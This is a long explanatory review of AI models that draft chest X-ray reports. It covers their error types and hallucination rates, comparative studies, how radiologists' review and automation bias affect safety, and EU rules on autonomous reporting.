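During training, the model sees an X-ray and has to predict each word of the radiologist's report from the words before it. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, give the standard penalty for wrong predictions, which training tries to make as small as possible:

penalty = −Σ log P(correct word | image, earlier words)

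If the model gave the correct word a probability of 90%, that word adds about 0.1 to the penalty, and if it gave the word 10%, the word adds 2.3. The formula doesn't include medical importance, so writing "left" instead of "right" may add no more to the penalty than choosing a harmless synonym. Myronenko and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, therefore added a second training stage that rewards the model when the abnormalities in its answer match the labels for the image.

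A model that learns by imitating radiologists' reports also copies the radiologists' habits. The developers of MAIRA-X used 3.1 million Mayo Clinic examinations from 2007 to 2023. Almost three-quarters had an earlier examination for comparison, so the model saw many phrases such as "no change since". About 300,000 reports contained four words or fewer, which turned out to mean that the X-ray was normal. The developers replaced these reports with three standard sentences. One of them rules out air and fluid around the lungs, even if the radiologist hadn't mentioned either. The model can also learn to repeat radiologists' mistakes. Reviewers found at least one error in about 15% of a sample of the original Mayo reports.

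Myronenko and colleagues at NVIDIA used a language model to expand 100,000 hospital reports into long, step-by-step explanations. In their published example, the original report doesn't mention the bones, but the expanded version describes the collarbones, shoulder blades and ribs as normal. A model trained on such text may learn to make statements that nobody has checked. The researchers acknowledge that the extra text adds some speculation, but expect the volume and variety of examples to outweigh it.

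A model can learn the style of reports more easily than their accuracy. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, trained a small model called Janus-Pro-CXR on a public American collection and then on reports from 27 hospitals, partly to adapt its writing style. Evaluators who judged only the language struggled to tell its drafts from published reports. But when they judged the content, the drafts averaged 3.22 out of 5, and a majority of the experts preferred the draft to the published report in only 15.1% of cases.

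### How a draft can go wrong

A draft report can be wrong in any sentence, while a normal-or-abnormal classifier can make only two kinds of mistake, clearing an abnormal X-ray or flagging a normal one. The invented examples below all describe the smoker's X-ray, which is normal except for the lump. The smoker has never had a chest X-ray before.

| Error | Sentence in the draft |
|---|---|
| Omits a finding | "The lungs are clear." |
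| Invents a finding | "There is a small amount of fluid around the right lung." |
| Gives the wrong side | "There is a one-centimetre nodule behind the right collarbone." |
| Refers to an earlier image that doesn't exist | "The nodule behind the left collarbone is unchanged since the previous X-ray." |

The last sentence may be the most dangerous. It puts the lump in the right place, but a nodule that hasn't grown is usually harmless, so a GP could reasonably decide to do nothing.

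Researchers call invented content hallucination, but they often use the word narrowly. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Stanford radiologist Amy Hong defines it as mentioning something that wasn't in the model's input, such as an earlier image that never existed. She estimates that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements. Researchers often count invented fluid around a lung separately, as a false positive, so a model with a low hallucination rate may still report a lot of disease that isn't there.

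An open-ended model may write a report even when the image isn't a chest X-ray. Myronenko and colleagues added training examples to teach their model to refuse photographs, CT images and irrelevant questions.

### Five models in an emergency department

The most detailed comparison of unedited drafts comes from Seoul National University Hospital. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 478 adults who came to the emergency department with a fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and CT scan on the same day. Five models each drafted a report from the frontal X-ray alone. Three chest radiologists then rated the drafts and the hospital's own report without knowing which was which. The researchers used the CT scans as the reference standard for individual findings.

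| | Hospital radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with minor edits or none | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Acceptable as written | 43.5% | 58.2% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
| Information the image couldn't supply | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
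| Sensitivity for cloudy areas in the lung | 60.7% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 39.3% | 16.3% |
| Specificity for cloudy areas in the lung | 85.1% | 70.6% | 47.5% | 82.8% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lung | 43.1% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 43.6% | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Sensitivity for nodules or masses | 20.5% | 36.6% | 26.8% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

AIRead, from the Korean company Soombit.ai, scored better than the radiologists on acceptability and had fewer serious misses. The other four models, which anyone can download, did worse than the radiologists on the main measure of acceptability. A model could write clearly and still miss abnormalities. Raters found Lingshu's language clear more often than the radiologists' (88% against 78%), but Lingshu mentioned only one of the 112 nodules or masses.

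AIRead's higher sensitivity came with more false alarms. It reported cloudy areas in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT scans showed none, compared with 33 for the radiologists. Its hallucination rate of 0.3% excludes these false alarms, because Lim and colleagues counted only information that a single frontal X-ray couldn't supply, such as a patient's history or a comparison with an earlier image.

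Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in the supplement to the journal version that they left the fields for earlier images and clinical information blank. This put MAIRA-2 at a disadvantage, because its developers had designed it to use both. Still, a safe model would leave out comparisons when it has no earlier images, and MAIRA-2 had the highest rate of invented information. In one draft, MedVersa described a communication with a physician, though it had no information about one.

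MedGemma's median report was 275 words long, compared with five for the radiologists and ten for AIRead. For a 26-year-old man with a large collapsed lung, MedGemma identified the air around the lung but suggested that the compressed lung tissue could be a tumour, infection or fluid. A radiologist would have to delete most of what it wrote before signing.

AIRead's design and training may explain part of its lead. Its image encoder locates suspicious regions, sorts them into 61 kinds of finding, and passes the results to the language model. AIRead was also trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports, many from Korean hospitals, compared with 510,000 for MAIRA-2 and about 122,000 for MedVersa.

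There are two reasons to doubt that AIRead is better than radiologists. Two of the senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, although a colleague with no ties to the company controlled the data and the analysis. The Korean radiologists also wrote very short reports, and may have seen some of the findings they didn't mention. For example, they reported only 16 of the 75 enlarged hearts, while AIRead reported 65.

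Lim and colleagues also suggest that a national strike by junior doctors may have hurt the radiologists' performance, because senior radiologists had to cover the emergency department. But the gap was almost as wide in the earlier reports, most of which residents (radiologists in training) had written before the strike. Raters found unacceptable, significant misses in 13.3% of those reports, compared with 5.6% of AIRead's drafts for the same patients. The residents' inexperience might explain the earlier gap, but it can't explain the later one, because senior radiologists were covering by then.

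The raters also often disagreed about whether an AIRead draft contained such a miss. Their agreement scored only 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores tend to be low when the thing being judged is rare, but it's still hard to be sure exactly how many serious misses AIRead made.

### Describing lines and tubes

Patients in intensive care often have several tubes and catheters, and their X-ray reports have to include where each one ends. The model MAIRA-X describes nine types of these devices. Sharma and colleagues had nine radiologists review its drafts and the original reports for 600 Mayo Clinic X-rays. Half of the X-rays were similar to those the hospital expected to use the model on, and the other half all showed at least one line or tube. Three reviewers checked each report without knowing whether a radiologist or the model had written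 it.

| | Original reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

Among the types of error, omissions differed the most. A radiologist can correct a wrong sentence by comparing it with the image, but can notice an omission only by finding something the draft never mentions.

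Sharma and colleagues describe the rates of critical errors as comparable, although their own analysis found that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The three most senior radiologists then reconsidered every report that anyone had marked as having a critical error, and decided by majority. This reduced the rates to 1.2% for the originals and 3.1% for the drafts. The drafts' rate had been about one and a half times the originals' and was now more than twice as high.

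MAIRA-X was particularly weak at identifying misplaced tubes, the ones doctors most need to know about. On a measure that combines missed and false reports, where 100 is perfect, it scored about 80 for describing whether tubes were correctly placed but only 41 for identifying the misplaced ones. Only 8.4% of the lines and tubes in the Mayo reports were misplaced, so the model had relatively few examples to learn from, even after the developers doubled their number in the training data.

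Both senior radiologists and residents rated the original reports higher than the drafts, but the difference was larger among the seniors. Sharma and colleagues suggest that experienced radiologists may be better at identifying errors in AI drafts. The residents marked more reports as having critical errors than the seniors did, so leniency doesn't explain the smaller difference in their ratings. They seem to have been less able to tell the better reports from the worse ones, which is a concern for any hospital that plans to have trainees check drafts.

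Even experienced readers disagreed about what needed correcting. For more than 80% of the sentence errors and omissions, only one of the three reviewers flagged a problem, so a study with one reviewer per report could easily produce a different error rate.

The results may not apply to other hospitals, because MAIRA-X was trained on Mayo's own reports. MAIRA-2, which was trained on public collections, performed much worse on Mayo X-rays.

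### Newer systems

Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 2 for research use in November 2026. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, reports that drafts from the company's software contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed, across 14 kinds of important finding. This suggests that the drafts could be a useful second opinion. To judge them as reports, we would also need to know how many abnormalities the drafts missed that the radiologist found, and how many the drafts invented.

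Outside researchers have tested the original Harrison.Rad 1. *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, by Harrison.ai's chief medical officer, Jarrel Seah, summarises two of these tests. In a 2026 study of 212 chest X-rays, radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham accepted up to 75.5% of the model's reports, compared with 16% to 57% for three other systems. In a 2025 challenge, radiologists accepted 65.4% of the model's reports and 79.6% of radiologists' reports. That gap of about 14 percentage points is much larger than the one for MAIRA-X. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai highlights AI challenge results* adds that 113 radiologists made 2,840 blinded evaluations of 117 reports in the challenge.

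Harrison.ai tested its next model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, on mock versions of a British radiology exam. The model scored 86.5, above the pass mark of 73.2, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 44. Seah says that this internal result is not conclusive. An exam score also doesn't measure how often the model omits or invents findings in its everyday drafts.

Two other evaluations from 2026 had mixed results. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study of several patient groups in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable by the standard criterion, a rate similar to the radiologists'. However, the AI reports were less likely to be acceptable without revision. They were also more sensitive and less specific than the radiologists' reports for abnormalities that needed attention, as AIRead's reports in Seoul were for cloudy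 areas on the X-rays.

*CPVB-RG* (2026) presents a model that uses earlier examinations. Radiologists judged 60.7% of its 135 reports completely correct, 28.9% had only minor omissions, and 4.4% were completely incorrect. The researchers selected the cases to cover a wide range of findings, so these rates don't predict the model's performance on a hospital's usual mix of patients.

### Could a drafting model report normal X-rays alone?

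At RSNA's 2025 annual meeting, radiologists debated whether AI should report chest X-rays autonomously. Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI was more than capable of it. Warren Gefter, also of the university, replied that current models weren't accurate or reliable enough, and 68.4% of respondents in an informal poll agreed with him. Most chest radiologists surveyed in the study ReachMD describes also thought the AI reports weren't reliable enough to replace their own.

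The debate was about all chest X-rays, and normal ones are easier. For normal X-rays, a hospital would need to know how many of the drafts that describe a normal chest are wrong. Acceptability doesn't measure this, because it averages over normal and abnormal X-rays. Sensitivity for individual findings doesn't either, because a draft that misses a nodule may still mention fluid around the lung, in which case the hospital could send the X-ray to a radiologist.

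A model that writes good drafts overall could still be unsafe for this purpose. Suppose its drafts mention at least one abnormality on 95% of abnormal X-rays and none on 80% of normal ones. In the invented hospital from earlier, where 700 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, it would describe 275 X-rays as normal and be wrong about 35 of them. Its false omission rate would be 12.7%, compared with 7.2% for the cautious classifier in the same example.

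To lower the error rate, developers would need a score for how likely the whole X-ray is to be abnormal, so that a hospital could choose an operating threshold. The probabilities of individual words are a poor substitute, because the model may divide its probability between "clear" and "unremarkable" even when it has detected no abnormality. AIRead's image encoder, which sorts findings into categories, might provide a better score. But researchers would have to test it in the same way as ChestLink, which the studies in Seoul and at the Mayo Clinic didn't do. On the current evidence, no drafting model is reliable enough to issue normal reports alone.

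Hong argues that autonomous reporting requires zero hallucination. A hospital can avoid invented text in normal reports without a perfect model, because these reports need very little drafting. Once a well-tested classifier has cleared an X-ray, the hospital can issue a few fixed sentences, much like those Mayo's researchers used to replace their shortest reports. The classifier may still miss disease, but the report can't refer to an earlier X-ray that never existed. A vision-language model is more useful for describing abnormal X-rays, which a radiologist would still have to read.

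## Does a radiologist's review catch the draft's errors?

Radiologists catch some of a draft's errors, but the main studies of drafts in hospitals didn't measure how many. Those studies found that reports written with drafts were, on average, at least as good as reports written without them. In experiments where researchers deliberately showed radiologists wrong AI output, many of the radiologists followed it.

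### Drafts in hospital use

In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested draft reports from their model, Janus-Pro-CXR, for 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists, with one to three years' experience, to work with or without the drafts. One radiologist from each group reported each patient's X-ray, and a senior radiologist then revised the reports and signed the final version.

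On a five-point quality scale, the juniors' reports averaged 4.36 with drafts and 4.12 without. The scores also varied less with drafts, which suggests the drafts mainly improved the weakest reports. For 54.3% of the patients, most of the expert panel preferred the report written with a draft. The average time per report fell 18%, from 148 to 121 seconds.

The group with drafts also diagnosed pneumonia more often, in 52.4% of patients compared with 36.1% in the group without drafts. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave the juniors the confidence to turn a "possible" diagnosis into a definite one. But both groups were reporting the same patients, so at least one group must have been wrong or too vague about dozens of them. The reference standard can't show which group was, because it was the signed report, which the senior radiologist had based on the juniors' versions.

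The study also had only ten radiologists in each group, so a few unusually quick or able ones could account for part of the difference. The main comparison left out patients with earlier X-rays, so it didn't test whether radiologists notice false comparisons with an older image. The paper doesn't report how many of the drafts' errors the juniors corrected, how many they left for the senior radiologist, or how long the senior's review took.

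In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied AI drafts in live use at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 American hospitals. Radiologists used drafts for 11,980 X-rays, 82% of them chest X-rays. The researchers compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had reported before they had drafts. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. On a typical chest X-ray, the words the radiologists changed, added or deleted came to 31% of the draft's length.

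Colleagues then rated 400 of the chest X-ray reports without knowing which half had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. These results are reassuring, but they wouldn't reveal a modest rise in missed disease. Radiologists issue corrections only for errors that somebody notices. If drafts doubled the rate of serious misses from 1% to 2%, the 200 rated reports that started as drafts would contain about four serious misses instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also wasn't randomised, and radiologists may have chosen to use drafts on easier X-rays.

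In one case at Northwestern, an emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung. A senior radiologist found it on review, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The AI had identified the collapsed lung, but researchers were testing its alerts in the background, where clinicians couldn't see them.

### Time spent writing and time spent looking

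Drafts could save time safely if they reduced only the time spent writing. Jeff Chang, co-founder of the reporting software company Rad AI, told Imaging Technology News that reporting has taken up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. If that's right, radiologists could save a lot of time without spending less of it on the images. But most studies record only the total time per report, which doesn't show whether radiologists saved time on writing or on looking at the images.

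Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of two medical students and six junior radiologists at a German hospital as each reported 35 bedside X-rays in three ways. On average, writing a report in their own words took 88 seconds, filling in an empty template took 37, and correcting a template that AI had already filled in took 25. The template alone therefore accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. Readers also looked at the image for about 11 seconds less with the AI's template than with free text, but this difference could have been due to chance.

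The readers were most accurate with the AI's help. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with a panel of six radiologists was 0.58 with free text, 0.60 with the empty template and 0.71 with the AI's version. The AI alone scored 0.81, so on balance the readers' changes made its answers worse. However, half of the readers were beginners, and the AI was trained on X-rays from the same hospital.

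*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore study in which eight experienced radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, reported the same ones with it. The researchers' tool turned the findings of Lunit's detection software into a draft, and the radiologists accepted or rejected each finding. The median time per report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds.

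The radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings from 46.7% of the X-rays, but added a finding it had missed to only 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues see both figures as signs that the radiologists stayed vigilant. The low rate of additions may mean that the AI missed very little. It may also mean that the radiologists overlooked what the AI had missed, because the tool made them consider every finding it suggested but didn't make them search for others. The study didn't test accuracy, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

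Myronenko and colleagues at NVIDIA tested their model with two radiologists and ten X-rays. For the eight abnormal X-rays, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes to 2.5 minutes with a full draft. But each radiologist had already seen the X-ray twice, once without AI and once with a list of suspected abnormalities, so the 2.5 minutes leaves out much of the time needed to examine a new X-ray.

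*Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes a tool that suggests text while the radiologist writes. Three radiologists spent 7.8% less time writing with the tool, though the difference could have been due to chance. The saving reached 27% for radiologists who accepted many of the suggestions.

| Study | Time per report without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
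|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, live use | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues, three hospitals | 148 seconds | 121 seconds | 18% |
| Myronenko and colleagues, abnormal X-rays | 5.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 55% |
| Khoobi and colleagues, bedside X-rays | 88 seconds | 25 seconds | 72% |
| Sridharan and colleagues, second reading | 2 minutes | 32 seconds | 73% |

Harrison.ai's own pilot falls in the middle, with drafts reducing radiologists' reporting time by 49%, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*. The two smallest savings come from the studies in which radiologists were reporting new patients' X-rays, so a hospital should probably expect savings closer to those.

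### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias can lead a radiologist to accept a false finding in the AI draft or to miss something the draft leaves out. Omissions are harder to guard against because a search for abnormalities has no obvious end. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, confident text may make the bias worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

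Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested both kinds of error on chest X-rays. Radiologists read the same 90 X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. In the last three sessions, the radiologists also saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from AI. In fact the researchers had chosen the verdicts, and had made 12 of them wrong: four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy chests labelled abnormal. These are the results for those 12 X-rays:

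| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong verdict, to be kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Wrong verdict, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong verdict, to be kept, with boxes around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists had recognised nearly all of the four cancers without help, but missed between a fifth and a third of them after the supposed AI called them normal. The exact percentages are uncertain, because they come from only four X-rays and five radiologists. (The researchers excluded a sixth, who had suspected the real purpose of the experiment.)

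Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed that individual radiologists can react very differently to boxes they believe came from AI. Three radiologists looked for lumps on 180 chest X-rays, with and without the boxes. The researchers told them that the boxes would mark 80% of the lumps and wrongly mark 20% of the healthy X-rays.

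On 12 X-rays, the lump had no box and nothing else was marked. One radiologist found eight of these lumps when reading without the AI, but only two when the AI seemed to have found nothing. The other two radiologists did slightly better than they had without it. The one who did worse was also by far the fastest, taking a median of about five seconds on X-rays where the boxes were right, compared with 13 and 15 seconds for the others. The test was too small to prove that speed was the cause, but a quick reader has less chance to find what the software missed.

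With the boxes, that radiologist had an overall sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, almost exactly the accuracy of the boxes alone. This was still an improvement on the radiologist's specificity without the boxes, which was only 63.3%. But a hospital that pays someone to check the software's work gains little if that person only becomes as accurate as the software.

### Does experience protect radiologists?

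Experience seems to help radiologists catch errors, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested score for how suspicious each breast X-ray looked. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

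A smaller experiment on brain scans gave a more encouraging result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw some scans on which AI had marked a bulging blood vessel that wasn't there. The share of these scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This result covers only false alarms, not disease the AI missed.

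For chest X-rays, the link with experience is less clear. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that years of experience didn't reliably predict who would benefit from AI. At the Mayo Clinic, senior radiologists marked down AI drafts more than residents did, which suggests they are better at spotting weak ones. But the Mayo reviewers' task was to look for errors, and radiologists with a long worklist may be less critical.

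*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which bad advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a person. Hospitals already accept this risk when senior radiologists check trainees' drafts, but a drafting model could write nearly all of a department's reports, whereas a trainee writes a small share.

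These experiments may overstate the problem in hospitals, because the readers knew their mistakes would not harm patients and may have been less careful. They may also understate it. The suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong on 12 of the last 40 images, and radiologists would have less reason to stay alert if a hospital's drafts were wrong much less often.

### Better on average, with weaker checking

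Drafts can reduce the total number of misses even if radiologists often fail to correct them. The share of abnormal X-rays that a radiologist misses when using drafts is:

misses with drafts = (share the draft misses × radiologist's miss rate on those) + (share the draft catches × radiologist's miss rate on those)

Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10% of abnormal X-rays. With AI drafts, the radiologist misses only 2% of the abnormal X-rays that the draft describes as abnormal, but 40% of those it describes as normal. If the drafts miss 5% of abnormal X-rays, the radiologist misses 3.9% overall. If the drafts miss 25%, the radiologist misses 11.5%, which is worse than working alone. Drafts stop reducing missed abnormalities when they miss about 21% of abnormal X-rays.

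Drafts that bad are plausible. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviews a large study in which raters marked 18.5% of unedited AI reports as missing something, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' reports.

A hospital can therefore get better reports on average while its radiologists become worse at catching the software's mistakes. The comparisons of average quality in China and at Northwestern wouldn't detect this, because researchers would need to identify the drafts that contained errors and count how many of those errors remained in the signed reports.

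### The trade-off between speed and safety

A draft saves radiologists only some of the writing time if they still search each image as thoroughly as they would without it. They save much more time if they read the draft, glance at the image and sign, but the signed report is then little more reliable than the software's draft.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, found the same problem outside radiology. Three doctors reviewed 24 AI-written reports on how well patients with long-term illnesses were following their treatment. The doctors changed an average of 8.3% of the text, yet they didn't feel they had saved time, because they were responsible for the reports and had to check everything. Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. Radiologists have at least one advantage over these doctors,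 since dictating a description of a complicated X-ray can take longer than checking a drafted description.

That advantage mostly disappears for normal X-rays. Myronenko and colleagues found almost no difference in time on the two normal X-rays in their test, because hospital systems already supply a standard normal report that needs few changes. Where such a template exists, an AI draft can save much time on a normal X-ray only if the radiologist spends less time looking at the image.

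In Singapore, the median time radiologists spent on X-rays that the software had classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds, and they signed a quarter of these in eight seconds or less. Part of the reduction probably came from the ready-made text and part from radiologists having seen the X-rays before. The study also used different systems to time the two sessions. Two of the radiologists in the Japanese eye-tracking study took nine or ten seconds to search the lungs without AI, so 12 seconds isn't necessarily careless. But they were looking for a single kind of abnormality, while a full report also covers the heart, the bones and any tubes.

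The GP clinic from the earlier example shows why a radiologist might hurry. The software classed 242 of its 1,000 X-rays as normal and was wrong about two of them. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each one classed as normal would need about eight hours and could catch at most two errors. At 12 seconds each, the work would take 48 minutes. Few people could stay alert when 120 drafts are correct for every one that is wrong. A hospital that let its radiologists sign normal drafts at a glance would be close to autonomous reporting, except that a radiologist would have signed each report and might be held responsible for it.

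### Can hospitals make the check stronger?

The most direct remedy is for radiologists to examine the image before seeing the draft. They could record whether it seems normal and list any abnormalities, and the software would then show its draft and highlight any differences. A false "lungs are clear" couldn't influence their initial search because they would have already finished it. Matsumoto and colleagues note that showing AI results only after a first reading lets radiologists carry out their usual systematic search.

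The AI can still help when radiologists read the X-ray first. The two radiologists in the NVIDIA test always did so, and in one case the AI's draft included a displaced windpipe that a reader had overlooked. The radiologists also agreed that the AI hadn't biased them towards wrong conclusions. They may have been right, since they had already formed their own view, but people aren't good judges of their own bias.

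Radiologists who read the X-ray before seeing the AI's draft lose any time it would have saved them on the search, but the German study suggests that they could keep much of the time saved on writing. Its readers cut their time by more than half with an empty template and no AI suggestions. Software could turn the radiologist's list of findings into sentences and then compare the list with the AI's draft. The German template covered only a handful of common findings on bedside X-rays, so the saving might be smaller for a full report.

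Bernstein and colleagues tested two other remedies. In one, the AI put boxes around suspicious areas, and the radiologists missed fewer of the cancers on X-rays that it had called normal (20.7% instead of 33.0%). This is odd, because those four X-rays had no boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays reduced the effort the radiologists needed for those, leaving them more for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may also have become more familiar with the X-rays.

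The other remedy was to tell radiologists that the hospital wouldn't keep the AI's verdict. This slightly reduced false alarms, from 86.0% to 80.5%. Missed cancers also fell, from 33.0% to 26.7%, but that could have been chance. The result suggests that some radiologists agree with AI partly because they don't want a record of having overruled it. The effect is too small to justify deleting the verdicts, because a hospital needs them to investigate its mistakes.

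Asking radiologists to accept or reject each statement, as the Singapore tool did, should help them catch invented findings but not omissions. The software could help with omissions by prompting them to check areas where abnormalities are easy to miss, such as behind the heart and collarbones, even when it had found nothing there. The studies described here didn't test such prompts, and radiologists might soon click through them without looking.

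### Should AI and radiologists handle separate cases?

Some researchers think hospitals should divide the cases between AI and radiologists instead of trying to improve the radiologist's review. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the predictions didn't consistently do so.

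Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should assign most cases either to AI alone or to a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

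The same radiologist can show automation bias and also give AI too little weight. They may overrule the AI about a shadow they have studied, yet rely on it for parts of the image they have barely looked at. Either habit loses some of the benefit of having two readers. The German study is consistent with this, since the AI alone was more accurate than the readers who edited its work.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol extended the argument in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). They propose giving AI and radiologists separate roles. In one arrangement, AI prepares information before the radiologist starts. In another, the radiologist interprets the image and AI then writes the report. In a third, the hospital assigns some cases to AI alone and others to radiologists, as in autonomous reporting of normal X-rays.

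People and AI do sometimes work well together. In the Chinese study, most of the experts preferred an AI draft edited by a junior radiologist to a report by a junior working alone for 54.3% of patients, but preferred the unedited AI draft for only 30.4%. Agarwal's results also may not apply to draft reporting, because his radiologists received predictions rather than full drafts. But a junior radiologist has more to gain from a draft than a specialist does, and a junior using AI may outperform a junior working alone without outperforming the best radiologist in the department.

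A second objection is that even a distracted radiologist catches some errors. In the worst condition of Bernstein's experiment, radiologists still identified two-thirds of the cancers that the AI had called normal. The AI alone would have missed all of those cancers. Supporters of dividing the work can answer that the software would handle only X-rays on which it had proved very reliable, and that radiologists could spend the time saved on harder ones.

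Letting software report some X-rays alone while radiologists review the rest depends on whether the software can tell which X-rays it is likely to get wrong. It can't always do this, and the Dutch software cleared a visible mass. The case for reporting without a radiologist is strongest for normal X-rays from groups with little disease, where a radiologist has to check many correct drafts to find one error. It is much weaker for abnormal X-rays, because their reports contain more statements that could be wrong and radiologists can use the patient's history.

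## What do European and British rules allow?

In the European Union, companies can legally sell software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and ChestLink has had the necessary certificate since 2022. Whether a hospital may use it that way also depends on national law. British rules on medical radiation probably forbid this use.

### How software gets a CE mark

A CE mark on a medical device is the manufacturer's declaration that the device meets EU requirements. EU law sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers of most class I devices can make the declaration on their own. For the higher classes, a notified body must first examine the product and its evidence. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities appoint.

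A notified body assesses a product for its intended use, which EU law calls its intended purpose. A May 2025 draft of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) explains that manufacturers define this purpose in the label, the instructions, the advertising and their own clinical evaluation. They need clinical evidence for every medical claim they make. (The group represents the EU's member states, and the final version of its guidance came out in June 2025.)

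The same program can therefore legally be two different products. Lunit sells INSIGHT CXR3 as an aid for detecting disease, but Schalekamp and colleagues showed that it could also clear normal X-rays. If Lunit advertised it for clearing X-rays that no radiologist would read, its intended purpose would change even if the code stayed the same. Hardian Health notes that marketing a device outside its certified purpose is illegal, so a company with a certificate for triage would need a new one to sell its device for autonomous reporting.

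### How Rule 11 sets the risk class

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on the harm that such a decision could cause:

- class III if it could cause death or an irreversible decline in health
- class IIb if it could cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery
- class IIa otherwise

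Almost any medical decision could kill someone in the worst case, so the rule is hard to apply literally. The Medical Device Coordination Group therefore offers a table, adapted from an international framework, that combines the patient's condition with the role of the software:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
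|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

An autonomous normal report seems to belong in the "diagnoses" column, because no person interprets the image before the GP receives the result. That would put the software in class IIb if the patient's condition is serious and in class III if it is critical. The group's draft lists image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke as an example of class III.

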